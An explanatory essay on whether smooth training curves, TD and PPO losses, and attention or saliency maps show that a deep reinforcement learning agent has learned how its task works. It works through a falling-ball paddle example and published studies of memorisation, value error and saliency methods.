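# Do smooth loss curves and attention shifts show that a deep reinforcement learning agent has learned how its task works?

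## The claim, and the rival explanations it must exclude

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts a neural network with many layers. These agents play video games, control robots and solve problems in mechanics. Their makers sometimes claim that an agent has learned how its task works, such as the structure of a game or the physics of the objects in it, and not just how to score well. Two pieces of evidence for this claim are a training curve that improves smoothly and a picture in which the network's attention moves to the objects that matter.

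The strength of this evidence depends on what the claim means and on what else could produce the same loss curve and attention shift. A toy problem makes both easier to see.

### A ball, a ledge and a paddle

A ball rolls off a ledge 5 m high at horizontal speed v. Gravity is 10 m/s² and there is no air resistance, so the ball falls for √(2h/g) = √(2 × 5/10) = 1 second and lands v metres from the foot of the ledge. A paddle on the ground has to catch it. The paddle starts at the foot of the ledge, moves fast, and reaches 0.5 m to each side of its centre. During training, the ball leaves the ledge only at 1, 2, 3 or 4 m/s.

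The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the ball and the paddle are, how the ball is moving, how high the ledge is and how strong gravity is. Instead of the state, the agent receives an *observation*, here the last few camera frames. One frame shows where the ball is, two show its speed, and three show how its speed is changing. An *action* is what the agent does at each step, here naming the spot the paddle should move to next. The *reward* is the number the environment returns after each action, 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes.

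An episode is one ball, from release to landing. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If the fall takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, a catch on the tenth step gives a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and a miss gives 0. A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy. Some agents learn such an estimate for every available action and then simply take the action with the highest value.

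The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent met during training and how often it met each one. Here it is very narrow, with only four speeds, one height and one strength of gravity.

### The claim in a form that can fail

"The agent has learned the physics of the falling ball" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the agent represents certain variables (speed, height, gravity) and the relation between them (landing distance = v√(2h/g)), uses this representation to choose where the paddle goes, and would still act correctly if the variables took other values. An internal representation that meets all these conditions is a *structured model*. A *world model* is a structured model of how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, and adds that a world model need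 not reproduce the world in full detail. For example, the paddle agent need not represent the ball's colour.

The parts about representing and using have a more exact version. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, cut the network in two at some layer. The first half turns an observation x into internal activations, z = f₁(x), and the second half turns the activations into an output, f₂(z). The observation comes from the world w by way of a camera, x = α(w). Let φ(w) be some quantity of interest, such as the ball's speed. The activations contain a model of that quantity if a simple function p, for instance a linear one, recovers it:

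p(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

to a good approximation. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could do the physics by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A *probe* is a small model trained to find such a function.

On its own the equation is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions:

- The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers the quantity straight from the observation. Otherwise it was in the data all along.
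- It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function recovers the quantity from the output. A paddle agent that outputs a target position will contain the landing point somewhere near its last layer, whatever its method, because the task demands it.
- It is *causal* only if some aspect of the output depends on the modelled quantity, so that altering the quantity inside the network alters the behaviour to match.

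The causal condition gives "uses" its meaning in the claim. The definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet it and still lack a world model in the survey's sense.

### Weaker claims that resemble it

The claim that an agent performs well is weaker than the claim that it has learned how its task works. A program could perfectly predict the next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li and colleagues don't find it helpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

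Another rival explanation is that the agent has only learned to react to the right object. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent for Atari video games around an attention layer, whose *attention weights* set how much each part of the input contributes to the layer's output. To test whether the agent acted on what it attended to or had merely memorised patterns in the game, they pasted an extra fish into Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, at a time and place where no fish appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot didn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues concluded that their agent can generalise "rather than memorizing fixed patterns of behavior".

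This is a good test of whether the agent is replaying a fixed sequence of moves, although the published evidence is one short sequence of frames. It does not show that the agent has a model of the game. A policy that turns towards anything fish-shaped and shoots would pass without representing how fish move or what a shot does.

A third weaker claim is that a probe can read some quantity from the activations. The network may not use that quantity. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, with the model in one part and the output computed entirely from the other. This would not be rare, because in a layer with very many dimensions, some linear function will probably pick out some simple fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores.

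An agent can also show the part of the claim about changed variables without showing the rest. In *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng and Zhu (2026) trained agents on the brachistochrone, the curve down which an object slides from one point to another in the shortest time. An agent starts from a simple guess, such as a straight line, and adjusts it step by step, receiving a positive reward when the travel time drops and a negative one when it rises. They trained each agent on at most three end points, all close together. They then froze the network and tested it on a dense grid of other end points, counting a success when the agent's curve matched the exact solution with an R² (a measure of fit, at most 1) of 0.90 or more. Agents trained on a single end point succeeded only close to it, while the agent trained on three succeeded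 over a large part of the grid.

They call this "mechanics intuition" and write that the agent generalises "as if it had formed an abstract, parameterized model of the underlying physics". The "as if" is appropriate because the experiment measured behaviour under changed conditions and did not test what the network represents. A probe would not easily have settled that question, because the agent receives the coordinates of the end point as separate input channels, so finding them in the activations would not meet the "learned" condition. The agent also had some outside help, since its answer is taken to be the fastest curve it passed through, as calculated from the known physics.

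### Four policies that catch every training ball

Here are four ways to move the paddle.

| Policy | What it takes from the ball's pixels | What it contains | Where it sends the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | speed | four stored pairs of speed and landing point | the landing point stored for the nearest training speed |
| Rule | speed | "go to distance v" | v metres from the ledge |
| Tracker | current horizontal position | nothing about the flight | under the ball, at every frame |
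| Predictor | speed, height, downward acceleration | v√(2h/g) | the computed landing point |

The table is a *lookup-table policy*, which returns the action stored for the most similar training state. The rule is a *shortcut* that works because of an accidental regularity in training. Speed and distance are different quantities, and their numerical values match only because every training ball falls for exactly one second. The tracker doesn't represent the future, and only the predictor contains a structured model of the fall.

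When the ball leaves at 3 m/s, the table looks up 3 and sends the paddle to 3 m. The rule gives 3 m directly. The predictor estimates gravity at 10 m/s² from how the ball's fall speeds up, reads the height as 5 m, and computes 3 × √1 = 3 m. The tracker moves the paddle 0.3 m every tenth of a second, so it is at 3 m when the ball lands. The same holds for the other three speeds, so all four policies catch every training ball and earn a return of 0.91 each time. Their value functions also agree from release to landing, because when a catch is certain, its value depends only on how many steps remain.

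Attention to the ball does not distinguish the four policies any better. A *saliency map* is a picture, computed after training, of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. It should highlight the ball for all four policies, because each computes its action from the ball's pixels. Such a map can exclude a policy that ignores the ball, such as one that has memorised the order in which the four speeds come up, but it cannot show which of the four policies is the predictor.

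In general, training shapes an agent only through the observations it receives, the actions it takes and the rewards that follow. If two policies choose the same action for every observation in the training distribution, they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards, so their training records are identical. No statistic computed from those records can distinguish the policies, even if training included a million more balls at the same four speeds.

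The table, the rule and the predictor are in this position, provided they commit to a spot at the same frame. The tracker keeps the paddle under the ball all the way, while the others send the paddle straight to the landing point to wait, so a film of the paddle would distinguish the tracker from them. But a predictor that paces the paddle to arrive just as the ball does would also keep it under the ball throughout, and the film could not distinguish that predictor from the tracker. To tell all four apart, we need to change the environment, such as the height of a ledge, or look inside the network.

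### Between memorising and modelling

A trained network usually doesn't match any one of these four policies exactly. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), nine agents learned CoinRun, a video game with a practically unlimited supply of levels. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth met a new level in every episode, about two million in all. All nine were then tested on new levels from the same distribution. The gap between training and test performance was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. Memorising did not stop at any particular number of levels, which suggests that the agents in between partly memorised and partly learned something more general.

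More varied training does not necessarily lead an agent to a structured model, either. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a fixed set of arcade-game levels seem to "merely memorize certain action sequences". Training on computer-generated levels overcame this, but it could lead the agents to overfit to the kind of level the generator produced. In the ball example, the shortcut "go to distance v" would still fit every training example if the speeds covered the whole range from 1 to 4 m/s, because each ball would still fall for one second. To rule out the shortcut, the training data must also vary the fall time, which the shortcut leaves out. Variety does help when it covers the relevant variable. Zhang (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*,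 found that agents generalised well once the simulated training data were diverse enough, though overfitting was more prominent when the observations came from natural images.

A single network can also contain a model of its task without always using it. Li and colleagues cite research on a network trained on the board game Othello, which found both an internal representation of the board and various brittle heuristics that the network uses for its predictions. It is therefore more useful to ask which of an agent's decisions depend on a model than whether the agent as a whole memorises or models.

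### Competence without a world model

A policy that copes with a wide range of situations may not contain a world model. The long argument over how baseball outfielders catch fly balls illustrates why. In one theory, the fielder predicts the ball's flight and runs to the landing point. *Embodied Heuristics* lists what even a simplified calculation would need: the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, the friction of the air and the strength of gravity. In the other theory, the fielder follows a simple visual rule without predicting anything.

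The best-known rule is Chapman's strategy: run so that the tangent of the angle at which you look up at the ball rises at a constant rate. Why this works takes three lines of algebra, which carry over to the ledge. Replace the paddle by a runner who starts a metres from the foot of the ledge and runs at a steady speed to the landing point, arriving at time T together with the ball. Since both move horizontally at constant speed, the gap between them shrinks evenly, and at time t it is a(T − t)/T. The height of the ball is ½g(T² − t²), which equals ½g(T − t)(T + t). Dividing height by gap gives the tangent:

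tan(angle) = gT(T + t)/2a

The factor (T − t) cancels, and the remaining expression grows at a constant rate. With a = 5 m and the numbers used above, it is 1 + t. A runner who keeps the tangent rising steadily is therefore on course for the catch and does not need to estimate gravity, speed, height or landing point.

Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, proved that the strategy also leads to the ball when air resistance bends its path, provided the runner can keep to it. In their simulations, controllers that predict the flight did much worse when their assumptions about air resistance were wrong. The visual rule, which uses no predictive model, generalized better across differences in air resistance but lost more performance under heavy random noise.

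Höfer and colleagues also had a simulated agent learn to catch by reinforcement learning, from a one-dimensional camera image and a reward for getting close to the ball. It arrived at a policy equivalent to Chapman's strategy. They had restricted the policy to a linear function of the image, which rules out trajectory predictors from the start, and they say plainly that the experiment was not meant to show which kind of policy learning favours. It does show that reinforcement learning can produce a competent catcher with no model of the flight in it. (Whether competence over a wide enough range of goals would force a model on an agent is a separate, mathematical question.)

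The inference fails in the other direction too. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) showed that catching strategies that look like heuristics can be solutions to an optimal control problem, meaning the best plans for an agent that is unsure of what it sees. *Computational elements of natural vision* includes a simulated outfielder of this type. Its running satisfies all the proposed visual rules, but the model behind it neither measures nor represents the angles in those rules. Someone who watched it run and concluded that it was following Chapman's strategy would be wrong about the mechanism.

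In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) compared two accounts of how people catch balls: a predictive model that includes gravity and a visual rule of Chapman's type. Because the two forecast nearly indistinguishable paths under normal gravity, they had people chase balls in virtual reality with gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth. People's paths changed as the predictive model forecast, and the visual rule fitted less well even with extra adjustable parameters. The data come from only 11 people, so the result is not conclusive, but more catches under normal gravity could not have distinguished the two accounts so clearly.

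## What a smooth training curve shows

A training curve plots one number against the amount of training. For a deep reinforcement learning agent, that number may be the return or one of several losses, which training is meant to reduce. Each curve measures something different on different data, and none compares what the network represents with how the task works.

### What each curve averages

**Return.** The simplest curve is the average return over the last N training episodes:

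average return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N

The episodes come from the current policy playing in the training environments, usually with some random actions mixed in for exploration. A rising curve is therefore direct evidence that the agent is getting better at the situations it trains on, but it doesn't show how the agent is doing so. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a program called Brute, which searches for a good fixed sequence of actions and never looks at the state of the game. At one time it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

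**Squared TD error.** A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and picks the action with the highest one. Its loss is

L(θ) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ is the network's weights, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights that the program updates periodically. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is how far the predicted value is from the reward received plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. The average is over a random sample from the *replay buffer*, a store of the agent's past steps, many of which come from earlier versions of the policy.

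**Policy loss and value loss.** Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy and a value function V side by side. After each round of play, it estimates how much better each action turned out than V had predicted. This difference is the *advantage*, A. The two losses are

policy loss = − average of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

value loss = average of [V(s) − R̂]²

The ratio ρ is an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy used during play. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ further than ε from 1, which discourages large policy changes in one round. R̂ is an estimate of the return from state s, usually made by combining observed rewards with V's predictions. Both averages cover only the latest round of play, which the program then discards.

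### Why these losses differ from a supervised loss

In supervised learning, a network trains on a fixed set of examples, each with a fixed correct answer, so a falling loss means that the network's answers on those examples are getting closer to the correct ones. None of the three losses above can be interpreted this simply.

The target of a DQN includes the network's own prediction, so it moves as the network learns. Suppose the paddle agent never leaves the foot of the ledge and its network predicts a value of 0 for everything. Every ball lands at least a metre away, every reward is 0, and the TD error at every step is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. The loss is therefore zero even though the agent misses every ball. If a random move then produces a catch, the loss rises because the agent has begun to learn. The TD error on the last step jumps to 1, and later updates create new errors as they spread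 the higher value back to earlier steps.

The training data also change as the agent learns, because its policy determines which states it visits. The loss can fall because the agent stays in situations it already predicts well, or rise because it has reached a new part of the game. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that overfitting to early experience does much more damage in this setting than in supervised learning, because early mistakes affect the data the agent goes on to collect and learn from.

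PPO's policy loss does not measure performance, and it can be flat at any level of skill. At the start of each round, the policy being updated is still the one that played, so ρ is 1 everywhere and the loss is minus the average advantage. Most implementations shift the advantages so that their average is zero. The loss then starts every round at zero, for a beginner or an expert, and dips slightly below zero as the program adjusts the policy.

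### Small TD errors with wrong values

TD error is an unreliable measure even of how accurate the predicted values are. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *Bellman error* from *value error*. The Bellman error is the TD error averaged over chance outcomes, so the two are identical when nothing is random. The value error is the difference between the predicted value and the true one. A program can compute the TD error from any recorded step, but it usually can't compute the value error because the true value is unknown.

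Their smallest example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and a reward of 0 everywhere, so every true value is 0. The data contain a single step, from s₀ to s₁. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose the network predicts 99 for s₀ and 100 for s₁. The TD error on the recorded step is

99 − (0 + 0.99 × 100) = 0

The loss is zero, but the predicted value of s₀ is wrong by 99. Any other value for s₁ would also allow zero loss, because no recorded step starts in s₁ to constrain it. Conversely, if the network correctly predicts 0 for s₀ but predicts −100 for s₁, the TD error on the same step is 99.

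Complete data remove this problem, but a small Bellman error can still accompany a large value error. If every prediction is too high by the same amount c, most of the error cancels between the two sides of the equation, leaving a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)c. With γ at 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1, the same as one whose predictions are off by 1 in random directions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

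They then looked for the effect in five standard simulated-robot tasks. For each task, they took a fully trained policy and used two methods to estimate its values from recorded data. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly, while fitted Q-evaluation keeps the target fixed between updates, as a DQN does. The table gives the results for the noisiest data, where the recorded behaviour differed most from the policy being evaluated. It reports Bellman errors as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

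| Task | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In every task, the method with the far smaller Bellman error estimated values less accurately. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises was no better a guide to how accurate the values were.

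A falling TD loss can still be informative. Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error and value error correlated strongly when they kept to one algorithm and to data from the policy under study. This evidence is weaker for a DQN, which learns from a buffer filled by older policies. Even accurate values would not show that the agent has learned how its task works, since a lookup table can hold the correct value of every training state.

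### Memorisers converge smoothly too

Memorisation alone can produce a smooth training curve. Suppose a game has 100 levels and each episode picks one at random. A program fails the first time it plays a level, finds the winning moves by the end of that episode, and replays them whenever the level comes back. After k episodes, the chance that it has already stored the moves for the next level is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63 per cent after 100 episodes and 95 per cent after 300. Averaged over enough runs, the return rises smoothly and levels off, although the program has learned only a list of moves for each level.

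Real networks can do something similar. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, leaving no relation between picture and label to learn. The network took somewhat longer to start fitting the labels, then converged quickly and fitted the training set perfectly, with the same learning-rate settings as for the true labels. The researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

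One of their networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy with both the true labels and the random ones. On new pictures, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

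Theorists still argue over this result a decade later. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it is awkward. These networks can fit random labels during training, so they must be able to represent more than simple rules, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. The capacity to memorise therefore does not show that a given network has memorised, but it does mean that low training loss cannot rule memorising out.

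Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues applied the test to reinforcement learning. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes at three levels of difficulty. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones, and the best possible score in every maze was 2.1. Training reward reached the optimum in every case. Test reward on new mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly at every level of difficulty.

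They then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, keeping the flips fixed for each training maze. With a flip probability of one half, an object's appearance is no guide to its reward, so nothing learned in training helps in a new maze. Agents trained on few mazes still came close to the best training score. With 10,000 of the hardest mazes, the networks could no longer memorise everything, but they still scored well above an untrained agent. Common precautions, such as random starting positions or making the agent repeat its last action at random, did not reliably prevent or detect this kind of overfitting.

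The limit on how much a network can memorise depends on the task. A different Zhang, working on continuous control, multiplied the reward by random numbers in a chosen share of cases. In one task, the network could not memorise these random rewards. It learned the true reward signal as long as some of it remained, and its performance collapsed when all the rewards were random. A smooth curve is therefore better evidence against memorising when the same network has failed to fit a scrambled version of the task. Few papers that rely on their training curves report such a control.

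### A loss that rose while the agent improved

An uneven loss curve doesn't show that an agent has failed to learn, just as smooth convergence doesn't show that it understands its task. In *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning*, Rüdiger, Schenke and Weber (2026) trained a DQN to choose which parcel to take next from a stacked container. At each step the agent sees the positions of 128 parcels and picks one. It gets +1 if the parcel can be lifted out and −1 if something is holding it down. About 20 per cent of the parcels can be lifted out at any time.

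Over 20 million training steps, the share of successful picks rose from 15 to 60 per cent. The loss fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again. The success rate kept improving while the loss rose, and improved more slowly after the loss peaked. Someone who saw only the loss curve might have stopped training while the agent was improving fastest.

Moving targets cannot be the cause, because Rüdiger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes the target just the immediate reward, +1 or −1. They suggest two explanations. The network may use the first phase to bring its weights into a suitable range. Or it may first learn to predict −1 for every parcel, which is right about 80 per cent of the time, and only later learn to tell the free parcels from the blocked ones.

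The loss could also rise because the training data change as the policy improves, even if the network gets no worse at anything. When one pick in five succeeds, a network that cannot tell good picks from bad can predict "failure" every time and usually be right. As successes and failures in the buffer become more evenly balanced, that network's average loss rises. With the paper's loss function, the best constant prediction has an average loss of about 0.28 when 20 per cent of picks succeed and 0.50 when half do. The paper's curves are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, but measuring the loss at intervals on one fixed set of parcels could test this one.

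### What averaging hides

In the game with 100 levels, the agent's score on each level jumps from failure to success in one episode. The overall curve is smooth because the jumps happen at different times. Averaging can turn many sudden changes into a gradual one, so a smooth curve does not show that the agent's method changed gradually.

A smooth training curve can also hide a large change. Researchers call it *grokking* when a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. In the best-known examples, a small network trains on part of a table of modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock). It soon gets the training entries right, but its accuracy on the missing entries stays low for a long time before climbing steeply. By then the training loss is already close to zero, so it barely changes as the network switches from memorised answers to a general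 method.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies two networks whose average loss hides the interesting part of what they learn. Both learned from examples instead of reward, but averaging has the same effect in either setting. One network predicted, square by square, which parts of a 16 × 16 grid are occupied, given that an unbroken cluster of occupied squares always runs from bottom to top. At most squares, either answer is compatible with such a cluster, and these squares dominate the loss throughout training. The prediction depends on whether the cluster stays connected only at a few critical squares, which contribute little to the total loss.

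The other network predicted how 64 particles in a box would move over a short interval as they fell and collided. Collisions are the hard part. To find out when the network learned to handle them, Hitchcock and colleagues asked how its loss would respond if the data contained slightly more collisions. They reweighted the data distribution q(x) to

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) e^(hψ(x))

where ψ(x) is the total collision force in state x. At h = 0 this is the training distribution, and raising h gives more weight to states with strong collisions. The *susceptibility* is, up to a constant factor, the rate at which the expected loss changes with h, where the expectation runs over networks with weights close to those of the trained one. A positive susceptibility means that more collisions would raise the loss, so the network suits calmer data better. A negative one means that they would lower it.

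They calculated the susceptibility in two ways. When they let only the attention heads vary (the parts of the network that pass information between particles), it was positive early in training and then quickly turned negative, just as the error on colliding particles dropped. When they let the whole network vary, the susceptibility stayed flat through this change.

The method requires someone to guess in advance which physical quantity matters. The evidence comes from only two synthetic systems, without a systematic check of how much the results depend on the sampling settings. Better prediction of collisions also doesn't prove that a network contains a structured model of them. But the change also showed up in the error on colliding particles, which is the ordinary loss computed only on those particles. Anyone who suspects that a network learned a skill suddenly can start by plotting the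 loss separately for the cases that require that skill.

### An inference from curves, examined

Wu and Yu (2025) draw this kind of conclusion in *Adaptive PID Control for Robotic Systems via Hierarchical Meta-Learning and Reinforcement Learning*. They tune PID controllers, which compute a motor command from the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change, each weighted by a number called a gain. One network predicts suitable gains from a robot's physical features, and a PPO agent then adjusts them while the robot moves.

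The first network's training and validation losses fall together and level off, which Wu and Yu read as "effective learning without overfitting". A validation curve is much better evidence than a training curve alone, but this one mainly tests whether the network can handle more near-copies of the robots it trained on. The simulated robots are all altered copies of a few base models, with masses within 10 per cent of the original and link lengths within 5 per cent. The paper also gives two different figures for the error on test robots, 3.33 per cent and 47.07 per cent. The higher figure would be worse than the 31.2 per cent it reports for training without any altered copies. Until that discrepancy is resolved, it is not safe to conclude that the network learned without overfitting.

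For the PPO agent, they infer "accurate value estimation" from a falling value loss and a rising *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that the value function accounts for. Both can happen even when the value estimates have a large bias. Explained variance, as usually computed, doesn't change if every prediction is too high by the same amount c. The value loss changes only a little, because PPO's return estimates contain most of the same bias. With their settings (γ = 0.99 and a mixing parameter λ = 0.95), the bias adds a difference of only 0.01c/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.17c, between the predictions and the return estimates over a long episode. The loss squares this difference, which leaves less than 3 per cent of c².

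The averages also mask differences between joints. On a robot arm, the PPO agent reduced the mean tracking error from 7.51° to 6.26°, but one of the nine joints accounts for 88 per cent of that gain. On a four-legged robot, the mean stayed at 5.91°, while six joints improved and six got worse. The curves do support the more modest claim that training was stable and the agent earned more reward on the arm as training went on.

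### What to ask for

The most useful addition to a training curve is a *held-out curve*, which plots the agent's return in situations never used to train it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* agrees with earlier work that using the same environments for training and testing has held back the use of methods against overfitting. Separating them is not difficult. In the maze experiments, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues ran an extra copy of the agent that kept fetching the latest weights, played only the test mazes and sent nothing back to the learner. The gap between the training and held-out curves shows overfitting as it develops.

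The choice of held-out situations matters as much as having them. For the paddle agent, a test at 2.5 m/s from the same ledge can reveal a crude lookup table, but only a change in the fall time reveals the shortcut "go to distance v".

The curves should also come from several complete training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and other chance events. Wu and Yu report results over 100 seeds, but these vary only the test trajectories and disturbances, so they don't show whether a second training run would turn out the same way. Their detailed results come from one seed that they describe as close to the median, but its average improvement is 10.0 per cent, while the mean over all 100 seeds is 4.81 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.64. Each training run is best plotted separately, because runs that jump at different times have a smooth average.

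Finally, researchers who train an agent should save *checkpoints*, copies of the network, at regular intervals and more often around any sudden change. Others can then use these to split the error by type of situation, follow the attention profile through training, or look for a change inside the network that the original curves did not show. If a simulator is available, they can also check the values directly by running the policy from a range of states to the end of the episode and comparing the returns it collects with the returns its value function predicted.

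## What attention weights and saliency maps measure

Training curves don't show which parts of the input an agent relies on, so researchers look at visualizations of attention weights and saliency maps to find out. Attention weights are numbers that the network computes and uses to choose an action. A saliency map comes from a separate calculation on the trained network and doesn't affect the network's actions.

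### Inside an attention layer

An attention layer receives a set of items, such as the regions of a picture. For each item i, the network computes a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ, both lists of numbers. (This kind of value has nothing to do with the value function.) It also computes a *query* q. The better a key matches the query, the more of that item's value goes into the layer's output:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

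output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The dot product q·kᵢ is the matching score. The first formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights aᵢ that add up to 1. Mott and colleagues use this form in their Atari agent. In *Attention or memory?*, Bramlage and Cortese (2020) first divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key.

Suppose the paddle agent's attention layer receives three items:

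| Item | Matching score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Ledge | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.73) |
| Paddle | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 0) | (0.18, 0) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.25, 0.73). The ball gets two thirds of the attention but contributes less than either of the other items, because its value vector is small. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction that accounts for the size of these vectors. Even the corrected figures don't measure importance, because later layers may use only part of the output. If the next layer uses only the first number, the ledge has no effect on the action despite contributing the most to the output.

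The items may also contain more than the picture shows. Mott and colleagues' agent shrinks a frame of 210 × 160 pixels to a grid of 27 × 20 cells before the attention layer. It uses convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, and a recurrent layer, which carries over information from earlier frames. A bright cell over the ball therefore combines information about the ball, its surroundings and earlier frames.

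### Three ways to compute a saliency map

The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which an output S changes when the input xᵢ changes slightly. For an agent, S may be the score of an action or the predicted value of the state. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the saliency map shows the magnitude of each.

A gradient covers only very small changes. The lookup table in the ball example sends the paddle to 3 m when the ball leaves at 3 m/s, and it still does so at 3.01 m/s. The gradient with respect to speed is therefore zero, although the table uses nothing but speed. (A blank map is not a reliable sign of a lookup table, because a neural network that has memorised a few answers usually varies smoothly between them.)

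*Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input x̄, such as a black picture, to the real input x:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

If the paddle's track ends at 4 m, the agent's target is v or 4, whichever is smaller. The gradient is zero for a ball at 5 m/s. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to 5 m/s, the gradient is 1 for the first 80 per cent and 0 after that, so the integrated gradient is 5 × 0.8 = 4, which equals the change in output between the baseline and the real input. With a baseline of 4.5 m/s, the integrated gradient would be 0, so the result depends on which baseline the researcher chooses.

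**Perturbation.** Perturbation methods change part of the picture and run the network again. In the version that Mott and colleagues used, the researcher blurs a small spot at position (i, j) and measures how far the action probabilities π move:

S(i, j) = ½‖π(X′ᵢⱼ) − π(X)‖²

where X is the original frame and X′ᵢⱼ the blurred one. Repeating this across the frame gives the map. Squaring the difference removes its direction, so the map doesn't show which action became more likely. The method can also miss information that appears twice. If the ball's shadow gives its position as well as the ball does, blurring either one alone may change nothing. Mott and colleagues add that such maps can't reveal a decision that depends on something being absent from the frame. The results depend on the kind of change too, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relays a suggestion that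 researchers first work out which kind suits the task.

**Relevance propagation** methods divide the output score among the inputs, working backward layer by layer. Suppose a neuron receives a 3 through a connection with weight 1 and a 1 through a connection with weight 2, for a total of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If the neuron has a relevance of 5, the program assigns 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

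*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one common version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, if the network has no bias terms and its neurons output zero for negative totals. A pixel with the value zero then gets no relevance. If the program codes black as 0, a black ball is invisible on the map, however much the agent depends on it. Some versions follow only selected neurons back through the network, which makes the maps more compact. A compact map from one of these versions is partly a result of that selection, so it does not show that the network itself is selective.

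### The case for trusting the maps

Mott and colleagues make the best case for reading attention maps as evidence, because they designed their agent to be read this way. All the information it takes from the current frame must pass through the weighted sum, so a region with almost no weight can contribute very little. To check this, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest and had the agent play four games again. Its performance did not degrade, which is good evidence that the agent can do without the low-weight regions. It doesn't show that all the high-weight regions matter, since a region with a high weight can still have a small value vector.

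They also compared the attention maps with blur-based saliency maps. In Ms. Pacman, the areas that affected the policy matched one of the agent's four sets of attention weights, and the areas that affected the predicted value matched another, which followed possible paths through the maze. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave matching results here, though this comparison illustrates the agreement and doesn't measure it systematically.

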